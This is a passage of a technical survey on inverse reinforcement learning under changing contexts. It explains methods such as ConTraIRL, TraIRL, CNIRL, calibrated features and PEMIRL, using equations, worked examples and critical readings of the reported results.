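$$\rho_\pi(s \mid d,\psi) = \rho_E(s \mid d,\psi), \qquad \rho_\pi(s \mid g,\psi) = \rho_E(s \mid g,\psi).$$

This conclusion requires encoders flexible enough to find any remaining difference, and enough data to estimate the occupancies. The training loss also equals the gap only approximately. The proof replaces $\log(1+e^x)$ with $\log 2 + x/2$, which is accurate when $x$ is near zero. However, $x$ is a difference in similarity divided by 0.07, so it can be far from zero. If the similarities differ by 0.3 and $x$ is negative, the approximation gives a loss of −1.45, while the real loss is 0.014 and can never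 be negative. The theorem therefore describes training best near its end, when expert and learner already look alike.

A policy can match the expert's occupancies for each factor separately without matching them in every pairing. Suppose there are two kinds of dynamics and two goals, all four pairings are equally common, and the expert spends half its time in some state A in each. A policy could spend 80% of its time in A in two pairings that share neither dynamics nor goal, and 20% in the other two. It would match the expert's average for each kind of dynamics and each goal, but be wrong in all four pairings. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because averaging over either factor cancels the interaction between them.

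For the source demonstrations alone to supply the right reference in a target pairing, the expert's occupancy there would also have to agree with the source contexts, factor by factor:

$$\rho_E^{\text{target}}(s \mid d^*,\psi) = \rho_E^{\text{source}}(s \mid d^*,\psi),$$

and likewise for $g^*$. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without anchors may be possible in that case, but that having seen both parts doesn't ensure it. The condition is demanding. An Ant that walks left moves through different velocities from an Ant that walks forwards on the same legs, so its occupancy given the legs will usually change with the goal. The anchors are there to make up the difference.

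### Results on pairings without full demonstrations

The Ant has 14 sets of working legs and four directions, giving 56 contexts. Gui and colleagues used 44 as sources and 12 as targets, and each set of legs appears in the sources with at least three of the four directions. HalfCheetah and Walker, two-legged robots that walk or run forwards or backwards, each have nine source and three target contexts. Swimmer has three of each. The table gives the true return in the target contexts as a share of the expert's.

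| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ConTraIRL with a single encoder | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.58 | – |

PCIL is an imitation method that also rewards similarity to expert codes, and SFM matches the expert's expected future features without learning an explicit reward. Both received the same labels and anchors as ConTraIRL, but they treat the dynamics and the goal as one joint context.

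With a single encoder, ConTraIRL's score on the Ant fell to 0.27. This shows that its own losses work badly without separate encoders, but a method can do well on these tasks without splitting the context, as PCIL did with 0.89. The fair estimate of what the whole design adds, with 20% of a target trajectory available, is its lead of 0.03 to 0.07 over the best method that doesn't split the context. Phase labels also contribute to that lead, since ConTraIRL scored 0.82 on the Ant without them, below both PCIL and SFM.

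The Swimmer result is the weakest evidence about recombination. In its source contexts, each setting of the joints occurs with only one direction: joint 1 with backwards, joint 2 with forwards, and all joints with backwards. These three cells aren't enough to fill in the rest of the table, even if the effects of joints and direction simply add. Raising the value of joint 2 by any amount and lowering the value of "forwards" by the same amount leaves all three cells unchanged but changes every missing one. The source demonstrations also contain no two trajectories with the same joints and different goals, so the dynamics encoder can learn to ignore the goal only from the anchors. Much of the 0.97 probably comes from the anchors.

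Plots of the codes suggest that the encoders separate the two factors. The dynamics codes cluster by dynamics with the goals mixed together, and the goal codes do the reverse. Each encoder receives its own factor's label as an input, so the clustering is unsurprising. The mixing is better evidence of separation, though a plot can't rule out that each code still contains some information about the other factor.

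ConTraIRL depends on labels for both factors, but it tolerates some mistakes in them. When Gui and colleagues corrupted up to 15% of the labels, its return fell more slowly than those of the baselines. They also tried to recover missing dynamics labels by grouping the expert states by their joint readings. To match each group to its dynamics, they ran random actions in each known environment and compared the readings. This gave the right label for 95.6% of trajectories. The task was fairly easy, since the number of possible dynamics was known and a disabled joint shows up directly in the readings.

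### What happens with fewer target states

The most informative experiment varies the number of anchors. On HalfCheetah, ConTraIRL's return in the target contexts is 0.95 when it receives 20% of the states from one expert trajectory, 0.53 with 10%, and 0.27 with 5%.

The return falls by more than two-thirds when only 5% of the anchors remain. The learner has still seen each leg setting and each goal in full source demonstrations. It also has the labels, the phase rules and both encoders, and it can practise in the target environment. This suggests that separate codes for dynamics and goals are not enough to produce a reward for a new pairing. ConTraIRL is therefore a few-shot method, and Gui and colleagues place fully zero-shot transfer outside the scope of their work.

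Factoring may still help a method learn more from a few examples. With 10% of the trajectory, returns fell to 0.31 for SFM and 0.34 for C-AIRL, an adversarial IRL method conditioned on the joint context. With 5%, they fell to 0.05 and 0.09. ConTraIRL's lead over the better of the two grew from 0.05 with the full set of anchors to 0.19 and 0.18 with the smaller sets. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one robot with three target contexts and the methods differ in more than factoring.

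The percentages also understate the demand for target data. To obtain a random fifth of the states in a trajectory, someone normally has to perform the whole task in the target context. For the hospital robot, an expert would have to take soup across a wet floor at least once, and could usually record the entire trip. Using few anchors helps when recording or labelling states is expensive, but much less when the demonstration itself is expensive or dangerous.

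### One shared abstraction when only the dynamics change

Splitting the context brings no clear benefit when the goal stays fixed. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) introduced TraIRL, an earlier method that uses a single encoder for all source tasks. When only the dynamics varied, TraIRL reached 0.96 to 0.98 of the expert's return on the four control tasks, and ConTraIRL reached 0.97 on all of them. When the goal varied too, TraIRL's score fell to between 0.50 and 0.57.

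TraIRL learns a description of the state that stays useful when the dynamics change. How an Ant's legs move depends heavily on which legs work, but its torso should move forwards in much the same way. A shared encoder compresses each state into a code, and a separate decoder for each task reconstructs the state from it. A discriminator learns to score the expert's codes above the learner's, and a small reward network learns to follow the discriminator's scores. When Gui and Doshi altered the inputs one at a time, the Ant's code changed most when they altered the torso's forward speed.

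Their condition for transfer uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the least average distance by which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Let $\rho^*_t$ and $\rho^*_i$ be the expert's distributions of codes in the target and in source task $i$, and $\rho_i$ the distribution from a policy trained on the learned reward in that source. If, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

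$$W_1(\rho^*_t,\rho^*_i) \le \alpha\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad W_1(\rho_i,\rho^*_i) \le (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$$

for every source, the triangle inequality gives $W_1(\rho^*_t,\rho_i) \le \varepsilon$, which is how they define a transferable reward. In other words, good behaviour has to look alike in source and target once encoded, and the learned reward has to reproduce it in the sources. A designer can't check the first requirement without demonstrations from the target. The definition also compares the target's expert with policies trained in the sources, so it places no direct limit on the loss of a policy trained in the target itself.

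Zero-shot transfer worked well in practice. Gui and Doshi learned one reward from two HalfCheetahs, one with its rear leg disabled and one with its front leg disabled, then used it to train a HalfCheetah with both legs working. Without any target demonstrations, this HalfCheetah reached a return of 5,835, or 91% of the expert's, compared with 70% for the best baseline. Using two sources mattered, because a reward learned only with the rear leg disabled led to a return of 4,867 in that setting but 533 when the front leg was disabled instead. One might expect this drop from the ambiguity under changed dynamics that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse.

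Choosing between versions of TraIRL by their returns in the source tasks can lead to picking the one that transfers worse. Reducing the weight of one penalty on the discriminator from 10 to 1 slightly improved the return in both source tasks but cut the return in the target task from 5,835 to 3,228.

Transfer also failed when the target needed something the sources didn't show. In one Ant test, leg 0 was disabled in both sources and was the only working leg in the target. TraIRL earned 152 there, compared with 1,655 for the expert. Adapting the encoder to one expert trajectory from the target raised TraIRL's result to 1,397.

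A change of goal caused a different kind of failure. Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a simulated robot arm feeding a person and used it to train the arm to scratch an itch. Both tasks involve moving a tool precisely to a spot on or near a person, but on the learned reward alone the arm scored −20.1, against −1.2 for the expert. The researchers had to specify the new goal themselves by adding a bonus for reaching the itch, which raised the score to −3.8. A baseline method with the same bonus reached only −10.1, so the learned reward did help with the approach.

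## Letting context change how much each feature matters

A person who puts safety ahead of speed may let a robot pass close to a cold stove but not a hot one. The person's priorities are the same in both cases, but the heat changes the saliency of the distance to the stove, or how much that feature matters in the current context.

A linear mapping from context to weights learns a person's priorities and each feature's saliency together. If it gives stove distance a weight of 4 in a hot kitchen, that number combines how much the person cares about safety with how dangerous the stove is. Someone with different priorities then has to provide new data on both. A learner that kept the two separate could reuse what it learned about stoves in other tasks.

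### Switching norms on and off

In the simplest case, context decides whether a rule applies at all. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* builds a method, CNIRL, on this idea. Each social norm $k$ has its own reward $R_k(s)$, a weighted sum of features that ignores the context, and $R_0$ is the reward for the robot's ordinary task. A neural network takes the state and the context and gives each reward an activation score. The scores are never negative and add up to one:

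$$R(s,c) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} a_k(s,c)\,R_k(s).$$

The robot can follow this weighted sum or only the reward with the highest score. Suppose a robot waiter is heading to the kitchen, and standing beside a guest earns 5 under the norm of serving that guest and 0 under the kitchen task. In the weighted sum, that position is worth 0.5 when the guest wants nothing and the norm's score is 0.1, but 4 when the guest asks for a drink and the score rises to 0.8.

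CNIRL learns the rewards and the scores from the same demonstrations by making the expert's actions more probable. For each reward, it computes how much better the expert's action is than the robot's average action. When the expert turns towards a thirsty guest, the turn might be 2 better than average under the serving norm and 1 worse under the kitchen task. Training then raises the norm's score in that context and lowers the task's score.

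Like the linear mapping, CNIRL reduces the computation needed for planning by keeping context out of the state. With 225 cells and five guests who each either want service or don't, including the context would mean planning over 7,200 states. The computation in a planning update grows with the square of the number of states, so planning for six rewards over 225 cells takes about 1/170 as much. This reduction depends on the robot observing the context without predicting it, so a CNIRL waiter won't move closer to a guest who is about to get thirsty.

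Guo and colleagues tested CNIRL on 500 simulated expert trajectories in each of two tasks. In the waiter task, CNIRL and three standard IRL methods all learned to help a single guest every time. In the harder task, a supply car follows a faster marathon runner. The car should drive to a supply point when the runner stops there for a break and stay clear when the runner is only passing. With one supply point, CNIRL never got in the runner's way, while maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood IRL failed to learn when to keep clear.

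With five guests or supply points, those two methods were too slow to run. Bayesian IRL could still serve the five guests, but it helped the runner less often than CNIRL did. CNIRL's running time grew linearly with the number of guests or supply points, while the other methods' running times grew exponentially. Bayesian IRL was still faster than CNIRL at the sizes tested. These results support the computational argument for separate norms, but they don't test transfer, because every norm and type of context in the test runs had appeared in training.

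The scores also mix saliency with priorities, because they implicitly rank the norms. If an expert walks past a waiting guest, the norm's low score could mean that it doesn't apply or that this expert cares more about reaching the kitchen. A robot that moves to a new household would need demonstrations that cover both saliency and priorities.

### Adjusting a feature before weighting it

Calibrated features are a later design that learns saliency and priorities in separate stages. Each ordinary feature $\phi_i(s)$, such as the distance to the stove, goes through its own small neural network, which also receives the state. Here the state includes the context, such as the heat of the stove. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted features:

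$$\phi'_i(s) = g_i\big(\phi_i(s),\,s;\,\psi_i\big), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi'_i(s),$$

where $\psi_i$ are the network's parameters. The weights $\theta_i$ stand for the person's priorities and stay the same in every context.

As an illustration, let $d$ be the distance to the stove and $h$ its heat, both between 0 and 1, and suppose the adjusted feature is

$$\phi'(d,h) = 1 - h(1-d).$$

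The feature equals 1 at any distance when the stove is cold, so distance has no effect on the reward. It equals $d$ when the stove is fully hot. Moving from a distance of 0.2 to 0.8 raises the feature by $0.6h$, so the feature's saliency is proportional to the heat $h$.

Now give the robot two routes. The short one passes the stove at a distance of 0.2 and scores 1 for speed. The detour passes at 0.8 and scores 0.7. With a weight of 1 on each feature, the totals are:

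| Heat | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 |

The robot takes the detour once the heat passes 0.5. For a person who gives speed a weight of 1.5, the threshold is 0.75. The robot has to learn how much weight this person gives speed, but it can keep everything it has learned about stoves.

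### Questions about a single feature

To train a network, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects a feature, such as distance from the stove, given the context. The person picks one or says they are equal. The two states may differ in heat as well as distance, so the person may have to compare passing close to a cool stove with staying far from a hot one.

The learner fits the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, using the adjusted feature in place of the reward. If $P$ is the predicted probability that the person picks the first state, the loss on one answer is

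$$\ell = -y\log P - (1-y)\log(1-P),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person picks the first state, 0 if they pick the second and ½ if they answer "equal". The full loss for feature $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi_i) = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\Big[\sum_{\text{choices}} \ell \;+\; \lambda_{E}\sum_{\text{equal}} \ell \;+\; \lambda_{\text{reg}} \sum_{\text{all pairs}}\big(\phi'_i(s_1)^2 + \phi'_i(s_2)^2\big)\Big].$$

The set $D_i$ contains the answers about that feature. The last term discourages large outputs, with $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ set to 0.0001.

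A person can show directly that a feature doesn't matter by answering "equal". Suppose both states have a cold stove and the network's outputs differ by 2. An "equal" answer then has a loss of 1.13, which falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the outputs match. Without this option, people would have to pick at random, and the network would need many such answers to average out the noise. The calibrated features method uses $\lambda_E = 10$, so each "equal" answer counts ten times as much as a choice.

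The robot then freezes the networks and asks which of two states the person prefers overall. With three features, this stage only has to learn three weights. Its loss has the same form, but the developers found that they got a better linear reward by replacing any pair the person called equal with another pair.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) had earlier combined comparisons of whole behaviours with questions about which features were important, and people reported a better experience than with comparisons alone. Those questions were about a person's priorities, whereas the questions for calibrated features are about how context affects one feature.

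Answers about a feature reveal the order of states more easily than the size of the differences between them. Squaring the illustrative feature leaves every pair in the same order, so a perfectly consistent person would give the same answers for both versions. But the squared version makes stove distance too important at intermediate heat. At $h = 0.5$, moving from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 0.45 instead of 0.3, although at $h = 1$ both versions gain 0.6. With equal weights, the robot would take the detour at half heat, when the person is indifferent between the two routes. People make more mistakes when two states are close, so inconsistent answers help indicate the size of the difference. The developers acknowledge the difficulty and found that some functions, including the one for distance to a person, were hard to recover accurately.

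### Results with simulated people

The developers tested the method on a simulated robot arm in three settings.

| Object carried | Features | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Height above table, distance to stove, distance to laptop | Weight of block, heat of stove |
| Cup | Angle of cup, distance to stove, distance to laptop | Fullness of cup, heat of stove |
| Utensil | Pointing at person, distance to stove, distance to person | Sharpness of utensil, heat of stove |

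A state consists of 23 numbers: the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the positions of the person, stove and laptop, and two numbers for the context. The true reward is a weighted sum of three true adjusted features, which the developers wrote themselves. Each weight is one of five values from −1 to 1, giving 125 possible rewards, ten of which the developers kept for testing. The simulated person sometimes makes mistakes, picking the better of two states 88% of the time when they differ by 0.1 on the quantity being compared.

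The main baseline, JointPref, learns from comparisons under 10, 25 or 50 different training rewards. One network compresses the state into seven numbers, and each training reward is a separate weighted sum of those numbers. To learn a new reward, JointPref trains an additional small network on top. JointPref learns the effects of context only implicitly, from what the training rewards have in common. Another baseline, SinglePref, uses the same design with one training reward.

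All methods used answers to the same number of preliminary questions: 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The developers then measured ranking accuracy on up to 1,000 held-out pairs of states, averaged over the ten test rewards and six random seeds. The table gives the results when context affected all three features, alongside those of the best multi-task baseline.

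| Setting | Calibrated, 5 reward questions | Baseline, 5 | Calibrated, 10 reward questions | Baseline, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.808 | 0.742 | 0.848 | 0.773 |
| Cup | 0.807 | 0.714 | 0.824 | 0.726 |
| Utensil | 0.793 | 0.754 | 0.823 | 0.775 |

The calibrated method's lead is between 4 and 10 percentage points. When context affected only one feature, the lead was between 5 and 15 points. The developers' claim of up to 15% better performance comes from the largest gap, 0.802 against 0.653. But in those tests, the calibrated method knew which feature the context affected and spent all 100 preliminary questions on it. It didn't have this advantage when context affected all three features.

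The comparison favours calibrated features in other ways too. The true reward has exactly the form the method assumes. The developers also chose 100 preliminary questions per feature because calibrated features had roughly stopped improving by then. With 50 training rewards, 100 questions leave JointPref only two per reward, and the experiments show that it needs more questions as the number of training rewards grows. In the baselines' favour, they could use more flexible reward networks and adjust the shared network to each new reward. The results are good evidence that feature questions use a small budget well when the assumed structure is right, but they don't show which method would do better with several thousand questions.

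Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect guide to behaviour here. Each test pair consists of two randomly drawn states, so the stove is usually hotter in one than in the other. A robot moving its arm can't change the stove's heat, so it has to choose between positions at the same heat. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well the learned reward ranks those positions.

### Counting every question

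The developers claim that calibrated features reach the same reward accuracy as the baselines with a tenth as many preference questions, counting only the questions in the second stage. If each method first used 300 preliminary questions, and a new reward then took 10 questions with calibrated features and 100 with a baseline, the totals would be 310 and 400.

| New rewards learned | Total with calibrated features | Total with baseline | Ratio |
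|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 400 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 400 | 1,300 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 10,300 | 7.9 |

The total saving approaches tenfold only if many rewards share the same adjusted features. (The pairs that the method skips as equal add little to its total, because fewer than one test pair in twenty was that close on average.)

Reusing calibrated features can also make the saving larger than the table shows. The developers had to retrain the baselines for each combination of features affected by context. Testing them on three features separately and together therefore took 600 preliminary questions in each setting (100 + 100 + 100 + 300), while calibrated features could reuse the same 300. Unlike calibrated features, JointPref also needs people to answer under many different training rewards.

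If people agree about the effects of context, such as a hot stove, a manufacturer can ask one person the 300 preliminary questions and use the answers for everybody. Otherwise, every household has to answer them first.

### What twelve people taught the robot

The developers studied this with 12 participants aged 22 to 65, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. After a practice round, each participant answered 100 questions about how the sharpness of a utensil should affect the robot's distance from a person, and 100 about how heat should affect its distance from a stove. They then inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature, trained on different numbers of their own answers. The table gives the averages over both features.

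| Answers used | Rating (4 to 28) | Rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unadjusted feature) | 12.3 | 3.29 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.79 |

All three trained versions got significantly higher ratings than the unadjusted feature, and the version trained on 50 answers did significantly better than the one trained on 25. Using 100 answers brought little further improvement. The rankings are less clear for stove distance, where the version trained on 25 answers had the same average rank as the unadjusted feature.

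The study shows that people can answer these questions consistently enough to teach a useful function. But participants saw only one alternative, a feature that ignored context, so the study doesn't show that the method works better for people than JointPref would. Participants also taught single features rather than whole rewards, so the evidence for the tenfold saving comes only from simulated people. And the instructions told participants which part of the context to think about, whereas a person at home might not know that a robot's mistakes near the stove have to do with heat.

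People's preferences varied considerably. For the utensil, six participants shared a general rule. For the stove, seven gave the same general rule, that the hand should stay further away as the heat rises, and the other five each described a variant. One of them made an exception for when the hand held a spatula. The network receives the whole state, so in principle it can represent an exception like this.

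The developers conclude that general preferences might be a starting point but that personalisation is crucial. Each person would then have to answer at least some of the feature questions. At the instructions' estimate of eight to ten minutes per 100 questions, answering 100 questions for each of three features would take about half an hour, or half that if 50 per feature are enough.

### Cold stoves and other gaps in the data

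The simulations tested new priorities but not new kinds of context. For each setting, the developers generated 10,000 states, drew both context numbers at random between 0 and 1, and used 80% of the states for training and the rest for testing. The test contexts therefore came from the same range as the training contexts. The person, stove and laptop never moved, so nine of the 23 numbers were constant. These experiments provide no evidence about a stove hotter than any in training, or one on the other side of the room.

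Even within this range, the method didn't learn that distance stops mattering when the stove is off in the simulations with continuous contexts. The developers attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important parts of the range, and their formulas show why this affects the stove in particular. At a normalised distance of 0.2, the true stove feature is 1 when the heat is exactly 0, but only 0.40 when the heat is 0.01. A random number between 0 and 1 is practically never exactly 0, so the training data contain no cold stoves, and the answers for barely warm ones suggest that distance matters a lot.

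The effect of a block's weight on its proper height above the table was easier to learn. In that formula, height stops mattering for weights below about 0.18, which make up nearly a fifth of the random contexts. The failure also didn't appear in the user study, where the heat took one of eight evenly spaced values, including zero. If those values are equally likely, at least one stove is off in nearly a quarter of random pairs.

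Better-chosen questions should therefore help, and the developers suggest active learning, in which the robot chooses its own questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a similar idea to rewards learned from demonstrations. The robot detects which features the demonstrations left underspecified and asks about those, which works better than asking at random.

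The developers also point to feature traces, in which a person guides the robot through a series of states where a feature steadily rises or falls. A trace of ten states provides 45 ordered pairs from a single context. Traces would be useful for a full cup near a laptop. The true feature there stays at 0 until the cup has moved 87% of the way to the maximum distance, so randomly chosen pairs contain little information about the narrow region beyond that point.

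### When the priorities change

Suppose a fire alarm goes off and the person cares three times as much about speed relative to stove distance. The weights $\theta_i$ can't change with the context, so the adjusted features have to change instead. If speed should have an effective weight of 1 on ordinary days, the model can represent the change by fixing the weight at 3 and letting the adjusted speed feature range from 0 to ⅓ on ordinary days and from 0 to 1 during an alarm.

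But questions about speed alone are unlikely to teach the network this. Faster is better with or without the alarm, so pairs from the same context get the same answers as before. Pairs that mix the two contexts might help, but a person asked which state better respects speed isn't asked how much distance from the stove they would give up for it. Overall preferences reveal that trade-off, but the robot asks about them only after the networks are frozen. If the comparisons come from both contexts, the learner will settle on a compromise weight that is too low during an alarm and too high otherwise.

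The developers claim only that high-level priorities often stay constant, so an emergency of this kind is consistent with their view. It does mean someone has to judge in advance which contexts affect saliency and which affect priorities. A designer who expects emergencies could learn a second set of weights for them and keep the same adjusted features. With three features, this adds only three numbers, but the robot needs a reliable way to tell when an emergency has begun.

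## Inferring a context that nobody has labelled

Suppose the ambulance service had recorded only the routes its drivers took, not how urgent each trip was. Some drivers were rushing to a cardiac arrest and others were taking patients home. A single reward fitted to all the trips could rank the routes wrongly, as it did with the scenic road and the closed bridge. But a learner can use clues in the routes to infer the context and the reward together. For example, a driver who cuts across a field to save two minutes is probably not on a routine transfer.

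### A prior shared by all tasks

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives every demonstration its own reward function. It assumes that these reward functions come from one distribution, which the learner estimates from the whole data set. The method needs no labels because the learner never has to know which demonstrations had the same purpose.

A Gaussian example shows how the trips inform one another. Let the weight on an off-road stretch vary from trip to trip with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The route taken on a new trip, considered alone, suggests a weight of $x$ with error variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimate then combines the two:

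$$\hat w = \frac{\tau^2 x + \sigma^2 \mu}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the earlier trips have a mean of −3 and a variance of 4, and the new trip alone gives an estimate of −7 with an error variance of 12. The combined estimate is −4, which is three-quarters of the way from −7 to the group mean. Three times as many route choices in the new trip would cut the error variance to 4 and give −5, and nine times as many would give −6. The combined estimate is also closer to the group mean when the earlier trips differ less from each other. If their variance were only 4/3, the original short trip would give −3.4.

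Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a Dirichlet distribution instead of a Gaussian, so each reward function divides a total of 1 among the states. They also allow for demonstrators who make mistakes. Their simplest algorithm draws many candidate distributions and rewards, then weights each candidate by how probable it makes the demonstrations.

In tests on small random problems, the learner saw one 50-step demonstration per task. The method with a shared prior found better policies than one that assumed a single reward for every task. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-reward method slowly got worse. The simulated rewards came from the kind of distribution that the shared-prior method assumes, so the tests show how the prior can help when it is correct.

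If the demonstrations are already grouped by task, a penalty can provide the same pull. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, learn a baseline reward for each demonstrator and penalise each task's reward for departing from it. On simulated hilly terrain with a different destination for each task, the penalty made the learned rewards considerably more accurate. The Huber penalty did best on average. It grows quadratically for small differences but only linearly for large ones, so the penalty for a difference of 10 is 9.5 instead of 50. This suits tasks that differ almost only in their destination, because the reward there has to be much higher than the baseline.

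### Sorting demonstrations into groups

A single Gaussian describes trips poorly when they come in distinct kinds. If half the trips are emergencies with a weight of −1 and half are routine transfers with a weight of −5, the mean is again −3 and the variance 4. The most likely weight under the fitted Gaussian is −3, even though no driver has that weight.

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) sorts the demonstrations into clusters and learns a reward for each. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster, given the current rewards. EM then refits each cluster's reward, weighting each trajectory by that probability, and repeats the two steps.

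Suppose a driver takes a shortcut that saves three minutes but has one off-road stretch. Under the emergency reward the shortcut scores 3 − 1 = 2, so a maximum-entropy driver takes it with probability 0.88. Under the routine reward it scores −2, and the probability is 0.12. If emergency and routine trips are equally common, this trip gets a weight of 0.88 as a demonstration for the emergency reward and 0.12 for the routine reward.

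Someone has to choose the number of clusters unless the method infers it. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers it with the Chinese restaurant process, a rule under which each demonstration tends to join a large cluster but can always start a new one. After six emergencies and three routine trips, for example, the tenth trip might have prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% of being an emergency, a routine trip or something new. The learner then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each cluster's reward explains the route. All the clusters share a base network that computes features of the state, and each has its own small network on top, so data from one kind of trip also help with the others.

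Most clustering methods have been limited to small problems. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most can only handle discrete states. It cites, for example, a study that sorted students by learning behaviour using 17 discrete features.

Clustering also limits the learner to a fixed set of rewards. It has to split a half-urgent trip, with a weight of −3, between two rewards that are both wrong for that trip. A learner that describes the context by a continuous variable could give such a trip its own value.

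### PEMIRL's objective

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced a method of this kind called PEMIRL. It represents the context by a short list of numbers, the code $m$, and trains three neural networks:

- an encoder $q_\psi(m \mid \tau)$, which takes a whole trajectory $\tau$ and outputs a probability distribution over codes
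- a reward $f_\theta(s,a,m)$
- a policy $\pi_\omega(a \mid s,m)$.

The training data are trajectories from many related tasks. The method doesn't require labels showing which trajectories belong to the same task, or the number of tasks. It does assume that the tasks have the same dynamics and starting states and differ only in their rewards.

For a given code, the reward defines a maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories:

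$$p_\theta(\tau \mid m) \propto \eta(s_1)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\; e^{\sum_t f_\theta(s_t,a_t,m)},$$

where $\eta$ is the distribution of starting states. The learner should bring this close to $p_E(\tau \mid m)$, the distribution of the experts' trajectories with that code.

Matching the experts is not enough, because the learner also chooses the codes. If the encoder outputs codes unrelated to the trajectories, the experts' trajectories look the same for every code. A reward that ignores $m$ then fits them as well as any other. PEMIRL prevents this by maximising the mutual information between codes and trajectories, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about the code behind it:

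$$I(m;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(m \mid \tau) - \log p(m)\right].$$

With two equally common codes, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69, if every trajectory reveals its code, and zero if the reward does not depend on the code.

The true posterior $p_\theta(m \mid \tau)$ is too hard to compute, so the encoder has to stand in for it. That adds a requirement that the two agree. With equal weights on all three parts, the learner minimises

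$$-I(m;\tau) + \mathbb{E}_{p(m)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(\tau)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(m \mid \tau)\,\|\,q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\big)\right].$$

Writing out the first and last parts makes the unknown posterior cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(m) - \log p_\theta(m \mid \tau)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(m \mid \tau) - \log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(m)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\right].$$

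The term $\mathbb{E}[\log p(m)]$ doesn't depend on the networks, so the learner can drop it. What remains to maximise is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p(m)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\big)\right] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m),\,\tau \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid m)}\left[\log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\right]}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}}.$$

The new term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ measures how well the encoder can recover a code from a trajectory generated to be good under that code's reward. With two possible codes, a trajectory contributes −0.11 if the encoder gives the right code a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if the encoder guesses blindly. Yu and colleagues multiplied this term by 0.1 in all their experiments, so matching the experts counted for more.

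### How adversarial IRL supplies the reward

The matching term still involves a sum over every possible trajectory, which is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. PEMIRL replaces that sum with adversarial IRL. A discriminator receives a state, an action and a code, and estimates the probability that they came from an expert and not from the policy:

$$D_\theta(s,a,m) = \frac{e^{f_\theta(s,a,m)}}{e^{f_\theta(s,a,m)} + \pi_\omega(a \mid s,m)}.$$

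The only part of the discriminator that learns is the reward $f_\theta$. Training it to tell experts from the policy therefore raises the reward of what experts do and lowers the reward of what only the policy does. The policy in turn trains on

$$\log D_\theta - \log(1 - D_\theta) = f_\theta(s,a,m) - \log \pi_\omega(a \mid s,m).$$

For instance, if the reward is −0.7 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.2, the discriminator outputs 0.71 and the policy receives a reward of −0.7 + 1.61 = 0.91. The 1.61 is a bonus for acting unpredictably, and it makes the policy's task a maximum-entropy problem. Once the policy has solved this problem, its trajectories follow $p_\theta(\tau \mid m)$ when the dynamics are deterministic, so the learner can also use them to estimate $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$.

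When the policy matches the experts, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and $f_\theta$ equals $\log \pi_\omega$. At that point, $f_\theta$ describes which actions are good in the training environment, and it could fail after a change in the dynamics, like the shaped reward after the roadworks. Yu and colleagues guard against this by building a potential into the reward:

$$f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},m) = r(s_t,m) + \gamma h(s_{t+1},m) - h(s_t,m).$$

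The potential $h$ can absorb what depends on the route, leaving $r$ to describe what the expert wants. The added terms use the state the agent actually reaches, so they cancel over an episode even under new dynamics. But $r$ depends only on the state, so the split can fail if experts care about the actions themselves, like the driver who dislikes turning across traffic.

### Training, and use with one new demonstration

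Yu and colleagues first train the encoder together with a policy that copies demonstrations, so the encoder's codes are informative from the start. They then repeat the following steps.

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations.
2. Use the encoder to infer a code from each demonstration in one batch.
3. Run the policy with each code, keeping the code fixed for the whole episode.
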